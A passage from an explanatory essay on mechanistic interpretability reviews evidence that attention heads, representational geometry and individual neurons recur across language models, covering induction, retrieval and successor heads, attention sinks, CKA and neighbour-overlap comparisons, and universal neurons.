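and it is high only where the preceding token matches the current one, which here means position 2. If position 2 scores 6 and the other four score 0, softmax gives position 2 a share of *e*⁶/(*e*⁶ + 4), or 99 per cent of the attention. The head's value and output matrices then copy the token they find there, which raises the score of "Quill" as the next token.

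The same steps complete any pattern A B … A with B, even when A and B are random tokens. An ordinary model with one attention layer can't do this, because the key at "Quill" has to contain information about the token before it, and only an earlier attention layer can move that information there.

Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence of a second method in GPT-2. In this version, the earlier head works at position 5, where it attends to the first "Mrs" and copies its position, which is 1. The induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends to position 2. This method needs position information in the residual stream. GPT-2 adds that information at the input, but models with rotary encoding don't. Two models can therefore pass the same test for induction heads but reach the answer by different steps.

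### The evidence from 34 models

Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads in 34 models. Some had one to six layers, with or without feed-forward layers, and a separate series ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The team defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head has to attend to the token that followed the current one the first time and raise that token's score. The definition leaves out the mechanism because the team couldn't trace it through the weights of models with feed-forward layers. Heads that met the definition formed in every model with more than one layer.

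This is good evidence of recurrence across sizes, but all the models came from one company, Anthropic, and each was trained only once. Trott's study of Pythia fills part of the gap, with nine seeds at each of four sizes. It concerns the other half of the circuit, heads that attend to the previous token. Trott found that these emerged in all four sizes after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. One curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95 per cent of the variation in how strongly the best such head attended to the previous token. Larger models developed these heads somewhat earlier and more sharply. The heads' positions in the network varied much more than their timing. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the study doesn't show that they pass on information from the previous token. Training choices also affect timing. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context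 Learning* (2025) reports that longer contexts delay induction heads.

Olsson and colleagues had a more ambitious hypothesis, that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than early ones. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th token and the 500th. In models with more than one layer, the difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural) during the same short stretch of training in which induction heads formed. This is a correlation, and something else that forms at the same time, such as a general ability to combine layers, could explain both.

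They therefore intervened in two ways. In one experiment they changed the design so that each head's key was a blend of the current token's key and the previous one's:

*k*′*ⱼ* = *a* *kⱼ* + (1 − *a*) *kⱼ₋₁*

where each head learns its own *a* between 0 and 1. The blend does the previous-token head's job, so one layer should now be enough. One-layer models did begin to learn in context, and two-layer models did so earlier than before. In the other experiment the team removed heads from trained models, more than 50,000 times in all. In small models without feed-forward layers, nearly all the in-context learning disappeared with the induction heads.

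The evidence gets weaker as the models get bigger. In small models with feed-forward layers, removing the heads showed that they contribute to in-context learning, but only suggested that they account for most of it. The team had no complete set of removals for the series that went up to 13 billion parameters, and only about 15 snapshots of each training run, so the claim about large models rested mainly on the correlation and on analogy with small ones.

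### Copying tokens and copying words

Olsson and colleagues expected the heads to do more than repeat text. In their 13-billion-parameter model, they found a head that passed the random-token test and also matched words across English, French and German sentences. Another head worked on lists where each line had, for instance, a month and a fruit, then a number for that combination. It put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. The researchers suggested that literal copying might be a special case of a looser operation that finds something similar earlier in the text and predicts what followed it.

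*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that largely different attention heads handle literal copying and copying by meaning. Feucht and colleagues studied Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, using words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". Each prompt contained random tokens followed by such a word, then the same random tokens again. They recorded each head's output just before the word was due to reappear, inserted it into a prompt whose first half had been replaced by unrelated tokens, and checked whether the model became more likely to produce "ax" after "w". A head that copies only the next token would make "w" more likely but not "ax". The heads that did make "ax" more likely tended to attend to the end of the word, where models usually store its meaning. Feucht and colleagues call these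 concept induction heads, and call the older, literal kind token induction heads. The highest-scoring heads of the two kinds overlapped little.

After its top token heads were removed, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate lists of words and supply synonyms and antonyms. Removing its top concept heads instead made it worse at those three tasks, but it copied nonsense as well as before. When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads and asked the model to repeat a sentence word for word, it paraphrased the sentence. Llama-3-8b, treated the same way, rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The difference between removing token heads and removing concept heads also appeared in Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b, but the results of removing token heads from Pythia-6.9b were less clear.

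The team also copied the outputs of 80 concept heads from a prompt for translating "child" from Spanish to Italian into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama-2-7b then tended to output the Chinese word for "child", so the heads seem to carry a meaning that the model can express in either Italian or Chinese.

These results strengthen the case for recurrence because they come from models by several developers. They also show that the original label covered at least two kinds of part. The claim about in-context learning has less support. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) argues that a different set of heads, which carry a description of the task, contributes most when a model learns from examples in its prompt. The findings differ partly because the measures differ. Olsson and colleagues tracked the loss on later tokens of ordinary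 text, where names and phrases often repeat, while the newer work tests accuracy on specific tasks. Token induction heads could greatly affect that loss but have little effect on task accuracy. Still, the broader claim never had causal evidence in large models, and it now looks doubtful for them.

### Heads that carry a task

Given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a capable model answers "late", so it must have worked out that the task is to give opposites. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task. To find these heads, the researchers averaged each head's output over many prompts for the task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer made sense, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured how much more likely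 the right answer became. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads that had the largest effect. Adding it to the residual stream on an unrelated prompt can make the model give the opposite of the word it has just read.

Function-vector heads and concept induction heads are easy to confuse because, in each of the two Llama models, the same head scores highest as both kinds. But Feucht and colleagues could separate their effects in Llama-2-7b. Transferring the outputs of function-vector heads from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one made the model translate the same word into English instead of Russian. Transferring the outputs of concept induction heads, as in the "child" experiment, changes the word but not the language.

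The evidence isn't uniform across models. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted function vectors from Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, using 16 to 80 attention heads depending on model size. In the Gemma 3 models, the vectors failed to make the model perform a task without examples. This might be a real difference between the families or a fault of the procedure, since the number of heads came from earlier work on other models.

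### Successor heads and retrieval heads

A successor head turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "3" into "4". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, identified such heads from their weights, without running the model on any text. For a token *t* they computed

scores = *W*(out) *W*(head) FeedForward₁(*W*(in) *t*)

where *W*(in) is the table of token vectors, FeedForward₁ is the first feed-forward layer, *W*(head) combines the head's value and output matrices, and *W*(out) is the model's final matrix. If *t* is "Monday" and "Tuesday" scores higher than any other day, the head passes for that token. A successor head has to pass for more than half the tokens in eight sequences, which include numbers, months and letters.

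Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters. The heads also seem to use similar internal codes. In Pythia-1.4B, numbers with the same last digit, such as "2", "32" and "172", share a component, and the team saw the same structure in Pythia-2.8B and a version of GPT-2 Medium. But GPT-2 Large has no successor head, although GPT-2 XL does.

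Retrieval heads copy a requested piece of information from a long text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, placed a sentence (the needle) in an unrelated document and asked the model about it. A head gets credit for a token of the answer if that token comes from the needle and is also the token to which the head attends most. Its retrieval score is

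tokens copied ÷ tokens in the needle

so a head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. After about 600 tests per model, Wu and colleagues counted any head with an average above 0.1 as a retrieval head. About 3 to 6 per cent of heads qualified in each model, while 45 to 73 per cent scored zero.

A model with its retrieval heads switched off still writes fluently but makes things up. One model, when asked about a document that recommends eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, suggested going to the beach instead. Removing the same number of other heads did much less damage.

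Wu and colleagues also compared the retrieval scores of heads in the same position in different models. The correlation was above 0.8 between a base model and versions made from it by further training, including a mixture-of-experts model probably built from Mistral 7B. Between families it was below 0.1, which the team attributed to different training recipes. But the numbering of heads is arbitrary, so two families with equivalent retrieval heads could still have a correlation near zero. A list of retrieval heads made for a base model should still be useful for models derived from it, but a new family needs a new search.

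### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so the usual explanation is that the head must attend to something even when no token is relevant, and it learns during training to attend to a token from which it copies almost no useful information.

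In Llama 2, feed-forward layers help create the attention sink at the first token. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found that an early feed-forward layer in the 13-billion-parameter model adds a very large vector to that token. Nearly all of the vector lies in directions that barely affect the scores of words in the vocabulary, so it can attract attention without disturbing the output. The 7- and 70-billion-parameter models have feed-forward layers with a similar tendency. When Cancedda filtered out the vector in the 13-billion-parameter model, a prompt about watching grizzly bears produced a string of repeated letters and fragments. The text stayed coherent when the filter removed a tenth of the directions but kept the vector.

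*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports attention sinks in all the left-to-right language models it examined, even small ones. The models' shared design explains much of this recurrence. Sinks didn't emerge in models of up to 1 billion parameters that used sigmoid attention, where the weights don't have to sum to one. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adding a gate that can bring each head's output close to zero eliminated sinks in a 1-billion-parameter model and a 15-billion-parameter mixture of experts.

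Sinks also matter less in some models than in others. According to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), masking them causes only small losses in models that fill in a text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that removing the sink at the first token can badly degrade a left-to-right model, although some of the heads that mostly attend to it may be expendable.

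| Part | What it does | How researchers identified it | Where they found it | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token induction head | Repeats the token that came next last time | Behaviour on repeated random tokens; patching | Every model with more than one layer in a set of 34; four later models in three families | Small attention-only models lose nearly all in-context learning; Llama-2-7b paraphrases instead of copying |
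| Concept induction head | Copies a whole word by its meaning | Patching, with words of several tokens | Four models in three families | Translation, synonyms and antonyms suffer; copying nonsense doesn't |
| Function-vector head | Carries a description of the task | Patching average outputs into prompts with shuffled answers | GPT-J, Llama, OLMo, Pythia and Qwen3; transfer failed in Gemma 3 | Tasks other than exact copying suffer |
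| Successor head | Moves to the next item in a sequence | Weights alone | Three families, 31 million to 12 billion parameters; none in GPT-2 Large | In Pythia-1.4B, the largest loss from any single head on all 64 numbered lists tested |
| Retrieval head | Copies requested information from a long text | Attention while the model answers | 11 models in four families | With 50 heads masked, every model tested scores below 50 on finding the needle |
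| Attention sink | Absorbs attention that a head doesn't need | Attention patterns | Most left-to-right models with softmax attention | Text breaks down in Llama 2 13B; small losses in masked diffusion models |

### One part, several tasks

A model can also use the same part for more than one task. This reuse leaves researchers with fewer parts to understand, but they learn nothing directly about other models from it.

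*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the circuits that GPT-2 Medium uses for two tasks. The first is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that appears only once. Other researchers had already worked out the circuit for this task in the smaller GPT-2 Small, and Merullo and colleagues found that it also describes GPT-2 Medium. The second task is to read a list of coloured objects and give the colour of one of them. About 78 per cent of the attention heads in the two circuits were the same, even though the tasks look unrelated.

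GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6 per cent of the colour questions right. Merullo and colleagues suspected that part of the name circuit wasn't working properly on the colour task. They adjusted four heads in the middle layers to behave as they do on the name task, and accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. This repair is more convincing than the overlap, because shared heads might do unrelated work in each task, whereas here the researchers used their knowledge of one circuit to work out how to fix the other. But the result comes from a single model, and both tasks involve choosing one item from several in the prompt and copying it. Tasks with less in common may share fewer heads.

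Retrieval heads are a broader example. When Wu and colleagues masked them in a version of Mistral 7B, the model did much worse on questions where it wrote out its reasoning first, because it had to keep referring back to the question and its earlier steps. Masking made little difference when the model answered directly from what it had learned in training.

### What a head's name leaves out

Researchers name an attention head after the test they used to find it. The test shows that the head can do something, but the head may mostly do something else on other text. If so, a list of recurring heads would overstate how much researchers know about each model.

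Gould and colleagues measured how much of the successor head's useful contribution in Pythia-1.4B came from succession, which is predicting the next item in a sequence. They sampled 128 passages at random from the model's training data and found the places where the head's direct contribution improved the prediction. Succession accounted for 38.2 per cent of the total improvement, and another 28.7 per cent fitted none of the team's categories. The rest came from copying earlier tokens, predicting items beyond the next one in a sequence, and completing acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (". When they removed the head in other ways, succession's share was between 27 and 33 per cent, or about 6 per cent when they counted only the head's effects through later parts of the model.

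The same head mattered most for the right answer on all 64 numbered lists that the team tried. But continuing sequences is less than half of what the head does, so the first result alone would be misleading. These figures cover one head in one model, and the share may differ for induction or retrieval heads.

One reply is that the extra jobs may be forms of one more general operation. This is plausible for induction heads. Feucht and colleagues found heads in Llama-2-7b that attend both to the next token and to the end of the next word, and they suggest that such heads may copy the next "thing", whether that is a token or a word. It is less plausible for the successor head, because no obvious operation yields both "Tuesday" from "Monday" and an acronym from a company's name.

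Researchers can also rely less on special tests. A score computed from weights, like the one for successor heads, doesn't depend on a choice of prompts, but it shows only what the head would write if it attended to a given token, not when it would attend there. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compares all 144 heads of GPT-2 on ordinary web text. It also offers another way to look for function-vector heads, which is to rank heads by how far their output on a task departs from their usual output. If methods as different as this one and patching picked out the same heads, the label would be less likely to be an artifact of the test.

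Parts that share a name can also work by different mechanisms. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in that model to a learned constant in the queries, the first feed-forward layer's effect on the position vectors, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any one of these weakened, removed or moved the sink. But each is absent from some other model that still has sinks, so those models must produce them differently. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) similarly argues that sinks that look alike can come from different computations, and that researchers have lacked a practical way to tell them apart.

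The heads in the table recur by Trott's minimal standard of shared function, with exceptions such as GPT-2 Large. This already saves work, because a researcher with a new model knows which heads to look for and has an existing test for each. But the researcher would still have to check how each head produces its result in that model and what else it does there.

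## Whether models arrange information in similar ways

Two models could both have induction heads and still arrange everything else they have learned differently, so Premise 2 also needs evidence about representations as a whole. Researchers compare the relations between items in each model, such as how close "Paris" lies to "Rome". They don't compare the vectors' numbers directly because the axes are arbitrary and the two models' vectors may not have the same number of dimensions.

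### Two measures of similarity

To compare two models, a researcher runs the same *n* items (words, sentences or images) through both and records one vector per item from a chosen layer of each.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares all the relations at once. Kornblith and colleagues introduced it as a way to compare networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). The researcher first subtracts each model's average vector from all of its vectors. If *Kᵢⱼ* is then the dot product of the first model's vectors for items *i* and *j*, and *Lᵢⱼ* is the same for the second model,

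CKA = Σ *Kᵢⱼ* *Lᵢⱼ* / √(Σ *Kᵢⱼ*² · Σ *Lᵢⱼ*²)

where the sums run over all pairs of items. A survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), describes this as the cosine of the angle between two tables of similarities. It ranges from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly scaling either model's space doesn't change it. CKA can also pick out the corresponding layers of identical networks trained from different starting points, which several older measures can't do, according to *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021).

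The other measure, mutual nearest neighbours, considers only which items are closest. If *Nᴬ*(*i*) and *Nᴮ*(*i*) are the sets of the *k* items nearest to item *i* in the two models, the score for that item is

|*Nᴬ*(*i*) ∩ *Nᴮ*(*i*)| / *k*

and the final score is the average over all items. Suppose *k* is 10 and the item is "Paris". Each model has a list of the ten items nearest to "Paris", and if the lists have two items in common, the score is 2/10, or 0.2. The order within each list doesn't matter. Two unrelated models would score about *k*/(*n* − 1), which is roughly 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

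The two measures can give different results. Suppose one model places "Paris", "Rome", "Cairo" and "banana" on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 6, while another places them at 0, 1, 3 and 100. Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so with *k* = 1 the neighbour score is a perfect 1. CKA is only 0.80 because it also depends on how far away "banana" is.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

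The best-known claim about similar representations comes from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024). In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they argue that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, and even on different kinds of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and texts correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that models trained on either one come to represent the same underlying world.

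Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. Fewer representations are adequate for a model that has to do many tasks than for a model that does one. A larger model can express more functions, so it is more likely to come close to the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend to fit their data in simple ways, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to be stronger in larger models, which would further narrow the range of likely representations.

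They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. It concerns contrastive learners, which learn to distinguish pairs of items that occur together from random pairs. The relevant quantity is pointwise mutual information:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)) ]

If red and orange pixels occur close together three times as often as they would by chance, their PMI is ln 3, or about 1.1. In the idealised world, the learner's best solution is a set of vectors whose dot products equal the PMI plus a constant. If every event also has exactly one image and exactly one sentence, the images occur together as often as the sentences do, so an image learner and a text learner end up with the same dot products. Real data don't meet this condition, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, a photograph can't easily convey a belief in free speech.

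Their first experiment compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, with *k* = 10. Models that solved more of the 19 test tasks had more similar representations. However, 49 of the 78 were small networks, each trained on a different collection of images, some of them synthetic. The weaker models may have differed because of their training data as much as their ability.

The second experiment compared language models with vision models by giving the vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. For each pair of models, Huh and colleagues scored every pairing of a layer in one with a layer in the other and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. More detailed captions also raised the scores.

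The highest score was only 0.16, so the two models shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. That is about 16 times the chance level but far below 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a major difference. They first tried CKA and found a very weak trend, then switched to neighbours, arguing that the exact distance between unrelated things such as an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. That argument is reasonable, but they chose the measure after seeing a weaker result from CKA. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that the link between performance and similarity is limited to neighbour overlap.

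### Shared data, width and depth

One objection is that the models agree because they learned from the same internet. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) write in *Back into Plato's Cave* that overlapping internet data would lead one to expect agreement on broad categories. Some of the vision models never saw text, so they shared no training files with the language models, but photographs and captions on the web depict many of the same things. None of these experiments shows whether the models converge on reality or on the web's depiction of it. The difference matters less for interpretation than for philosophy, since most large models learn from the web, but it would matter for a model trained on something else, such as protein sequences.

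Another objection is that bigger models get higher scores whether or not they are more alike. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) attributes this to width and depth. Width matters because CKA between unrelated representations isn't zero, and it grows with the ratio of the vectors' length to the number of items. This ratio ranged from 0.19 to 8 in the paper's replication of the image and caption experiment. Depth matters because two models with 12 layers each offer 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two with 48 layers offer 2,304, so the highest score will tend to be higher even if the models have nothing in common.

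To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, recomputed the highest score, and repeated this many times. They took a threshold τ that shuffled data exceed only about 5 per cent of the time, and rescaled the real score *s* to

max( (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, and a large model scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.55. The corrected scores are 0.17 for the small model and 0.11 for the large one, so the large model scores higher only before the correction.

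Across 204 pairs of models, this correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the quality of the language model from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The correction barely affects that measure because its chance level depends on *k* and *n* but not on the size of the model. Gröger and colleagues also found no agreement on the distances between close neighbours. They conclude that models are converging on which items are near each other but not on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

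The correction may also distort the result, however. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the layers with the highest chance scores, those whose vectors vary in the most directions, tend to set the threshold. The real match may be strongest in different layers. In the example above, the threshold of 0.55 could come from one pair of layers and the score of 0.60 from another with a much lower chance level, in which case the correction is too harsh. With the original LLaMA models, correcting the maximum turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at mid-depth or at the end, the corrected CKA trend with language model size kept its sign. So the evidence for overall convergence is weaker than it appeared from the raw scores, but Gröger and colleagues haven't shown that convergence is absent.

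### The number of items

Neighbour overlap has a different weakness, because a small collection can make two models look more alike than they are. With only 1,024 images, a vision model and a language model may agree on the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car because the collection contains just one other car. With millions of images, the vision model may choose a car in the same pose, while the language model chooses a caption about the same make.

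Koepke and colleagues tested this with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B. With *k* = 10, the overlap fell from 0.135 for 1,024 items to 0.008 for 15 million. The overlap between models of the same kind, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. The tendency for stronger language models to match vision models better also disappeared when the collection grew to a million items.

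But ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1 per cent, whereas ten out of 15 million are the nearest 0.00007 per cent. Shi and colleagues therefore attribute at least part of the fall to the finer scale of the comparison. Koepke and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. When they increased *k* to keep it at 1 per cent of the collection, the overlap stayed stable and the trend with model strength returned. The two teams disagree more about what counts as convergence than about the facts. Vision and language models arrange information similarly at a coarse scale, but nobody has shown that they do so at a fine scale.

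Even the coarse trend may be levelling off. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original experiment with 55 language models, including recent ones. The earlier trend partly predicted these models' scores when ability was measured by next-word prediction or simple common sense. When ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the old trend line predicted the newer models' scores less accurately than simply using their average. The experiment did not vary the vision models, though, so better ones might raise the limit.

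For interpreting language models, how they compare with each other matters more than how they compare with vision models. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models captions for photographs in ImageNet, a collection sorted into classes such as dog breeds. Within each class, they ranked pairs of captions by how far apart each model placed them, then correlated the rankings between models. The correlations were between 0.94 and 0.98, even for models from different families. Two vision models from different families scored about 0.82 on a similar test over the whole collection, and vision–language pairs reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the level for vision models. The text was all captions, so the result for language models may not hold for code or legal argument, but it suggests that they can make similar fine distinctions as well as similar broad ones.

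Models may arrange information in similar ways partly because they share a design. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) found that small recurrent networks clustered by architecture, whether compared using CKA or another similarity measure.

### Translation without paired examples

If two models arrange texts in the same way, researchers should be able to translate one model's vectors into the other's, even without knowing which vectors represent the same text. Similarly, two maps of Europe's cities can be lined up without the city names, because the cities form an irregular pattern that fits in only one position.

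Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this with embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that software can search by meaning. Their method, vec2vec, trains small networks that carry each model's vectors into a common space and out again into either model's own space. The training data are two sets of a million vectors, one from each model and each made from different texts, so there are no pairs to learn from. Training pursues four goals:

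- A second network, trained to tell real vectors from translated ones, should fail to do so, both in the common space and in the models' own spaces.
- A vector that goes into the common space and back to its own model should return unchanged.
- A vector translated into the other model's space and back should also return unchanged.
- The similarities between vectors should stay the same after translation.

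Jha and colleagues tested each translation by comparing it with the vector that the target model produces for the same text. They measured the cosine similarity of the two vectors and how often the correct vector was the closest candidate to the translation. The table shows the range across pairs of models. CLIP was trained partly on images, and the other five are text models.

| Test texts | Candidates | Cosine similarity | Correct vector closest |
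|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia questions and answers, as in training | 8,192 | 0.74 to 0.92 | 82 to 100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 0.67 to 0.90 | 53 to 100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 0.66 to 0.91 | 1 to 100% |
| Wikipedia questions and answers, to or from CLIP | 8,192 | 0.62 to 0.78 | 0 to 72% |

The last column is more informative, because a simpler matching method also reached a cosine of 0.85 between one pair of text models but almost never picked the right text. Three of the text models are built on the same older network, BERT, and pairs of these were easy to match, since the untranslated vectors already found the right text at least 99 per cent of the time. The impressive results are for models with different origins, where untranslated vectors did no better than chance and vec2vec was right at least 82 per cent of the time on familiar text.

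The method is also fragile. Training is unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it from several starting points and kept the best run. For the pair of models they tested, accuracy fell from 91 per cent to zero when they stopped training the system to preserve similarities between vectors, or to return a vector unchanged after translating it to the other space and back. With 10,000 vectors from one of the models instead of a million, accuracy was 1 per cent, but 50,000 were enough to reach 81 per cent. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), replaces the translation networks with linear transformations.

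Jha and colleagues see their results as compelling evidence for a strong form of the Platonic hypothesis, limited to models with the same objective and kind of input. The evidence is good for the models they tested. But developers train embedding models specifically to put similar texts close together, which may make their maps unusually alike. The six models in the table also have fewer than 300 million parameters each, and the vectors are the models' final outputs, whereas interpretation mostly concerns the intermediate layers.

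### Similar maps and different computations

Two models whose maps match perfectly may still compute in different ways. For example, one version of the two-neuron network returns the larger of two numbers and the other returns the smaller, but the neurons take the same values in both. The two versions therefore have a CKA of 1, and each input has the same neighbours in both.

Two networks can also give the same answers but have different maps. Suppose one network stores the numbers *a* and *b* as the vector (*a*, *b*) and outputs *a* + *b*. Another stores (10*a*, *b*) and outputs one tenth of the first entry plus the second, which is also *a* + *b*. In the first network, the input (1, 0) is half as far from (0, 0) as (0, 2) is. In the second, it is five times as far. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed deep networks without nonlinear functions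 mathematically and found that similar representations and similar behaviour can each occur without the other.

They also found an exception in networks that have to keep working when their weights are slightly disturbed. These networks have much less freedom and must use a representation suited to their task. Training might favour such networks, in which case similar maps would be stronger evidence about computation than the simple examples suggest. Whether it does so in large transformers is a separate question. Shi and colleagues show theoretically that penalising large weights, a common practice, makes separate runs of a simple linear network settle on the same distances. But their experiments on trained networks outside the theory's assumptions contradicted several of its predictions.

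*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) appears to contradict Braun and colleagues, since it proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. However, it uses a stricter definition, under which two representations are similar only if they are equally useful for reconstructing the whole input. Such representations are equally useful for any task that depends on the input, but the guarantee doesn't cover how the rest of the network uses them. In the two-neuron network, the stored numbers are enough to find either the larger or the smaller number, and only the output weights determine which one the network produces.

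A matching map of similarities also doesn't show what any part of it represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies an old puzzle from philosophy, the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs for horses and also for cows seen at dusk, it might represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "horse or cow at dusk" and always be right. Two models can agree on every similarity without settling which of these the state represents. Whole-map scores also average over everything the models represent, so two models can score high even if particular features are present in only one of them.

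What similar geometry does offer an interpreter is a possible map from one model's space to another's. In the simplest case this is a matrix *M* and a constant *c* such that

*h*(new model) ≈ *M* *h*(old model) + *c*

for the same text at corresponding layers. An interpreter with access to both models doesn't need vec2vec to find it, because running the same texts through both gives any number of matched pairs. Armstrong and colleagues used maps of this kind to transfer their refusal direction. The fit will be only as fine as the agreement between the two models. If they share broad categories but not the order within them, a translated direction for "poodle" may point towards dogs in general.

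## Whether models contain the same features

A map from one model's space to another's is useful only if the second model has the feature the researcher wants to carry over. Comparisons of whole spaces can't show whether it does, so researchers have looked for individual features that pairs of models share, first among neurons and then among the features that sparse autoencoders extract.

### Universal neurons

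Gurnee and colleagues ran 100 million tokens of text through five GPT-2 Medium models that differ only in their random seed, and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. They matched each of the 98,304 neurons in one model to the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

With so many candidates, the best correlation could be fairly high even if no neuron did the same job. The team therefore built a baseline by replacing the neurons in each layer of the other model with random mixtures of them, and searching for the best match among the mixtures. A neuron's excess correlation is

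excess = average over the other models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a mixture)

If a neuron's best matches average 0.8 and the best mixtures average 0.2, the excess is 0.6. The team counted a neuron as universal if its excess was above 0.5. If the mixtures averaged 0.5 instead, the excess would be only 0.3, and there would be little reason to think the individual neuron mattered.

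Only 1,253 neurons passed, or about 1.3 per cent. The share was nearly the same in Pythia-160M and about 4 per cent in GPT-2 Small. Gurnee and colleagues say the threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, so the exact share means little. But a neuron with a close match in one model usually had one in all four, because its best correlation in the most similar model was on average only 0.05 higher than in the least similar one. Matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths.

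Most universal neurons are easy to describe, and the team sorted many of them into families:

- Unigram neurons respond to one word or part of a word. They are the most common type and sit mainly in the first two layers. Some respond to a single letter, and the team found universal neurons of this type for 18 of the 26 letters.
- Previous-token neurons respond to the token before the current one.
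- Position neurons respond to a token's place in the text.
- Syntax neurons respond to grammatical features such as negation, plurals and verb forms.
- Semantic neurons respond to a topic or context, such as places in Canada or medical writing.

Other universal neurons are easier to describe by their effect on the output. Some raise the probability of a set of tokens, such as years, and others lower it. A neuron that lowers the probability of years is most active when the next token is a year, perhaps because the model uses it to moderate a plausible but uncertain prediction. In the five GPT-2 Medium models, and in Pythia models of several sizes, neurons that raise probabilities become common after the halfway point, and neurons that lower probabilities predominate in the last layers. A few neurons effectively switch off an attention head by increasing its attention to the first token, the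 usual attention sink.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 Small models through training. At the first snapshot, a quarter of the way through, 4.7 per cent of neurons were universal by the same threshold, and by three quarters of the way 5.7 per cent were. More than 80 per cent of the neurons universal at one snapshot were still universal at the next, and more than 90 per cent in the last two layers. Because the first snapshot came so late, the study doesn't show when universal neurons first form.

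When the team switched off the universal neurons, the models' predictions changed substantially, especially if those neurons were in the first layer. Switching off all the others, about 95 per cent of the total, reportedly made very little difference. If that is right, GPT-2 Small could do without most of its neurons, which is surprising enough that someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

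Counting matching neurons probably understates how much models have in common, because two models can share a feature that is spread over many neurons even if no single neuron matches. For this reason, Gurnee and colleagues suggested repeating their experiments on dictionaries of features.

### Matching features across models

To match features between two models, researchers usually compare when the features are active:

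1. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer of each model.
2. They run the same text through both models and record how active each feature is at each token.
3. They correlate every feature in one dictionary with every feature in the other, and pair each feature with the one that correlates best.
4. They compute a similarity score for the pairs and compare it with the score for random pairings.

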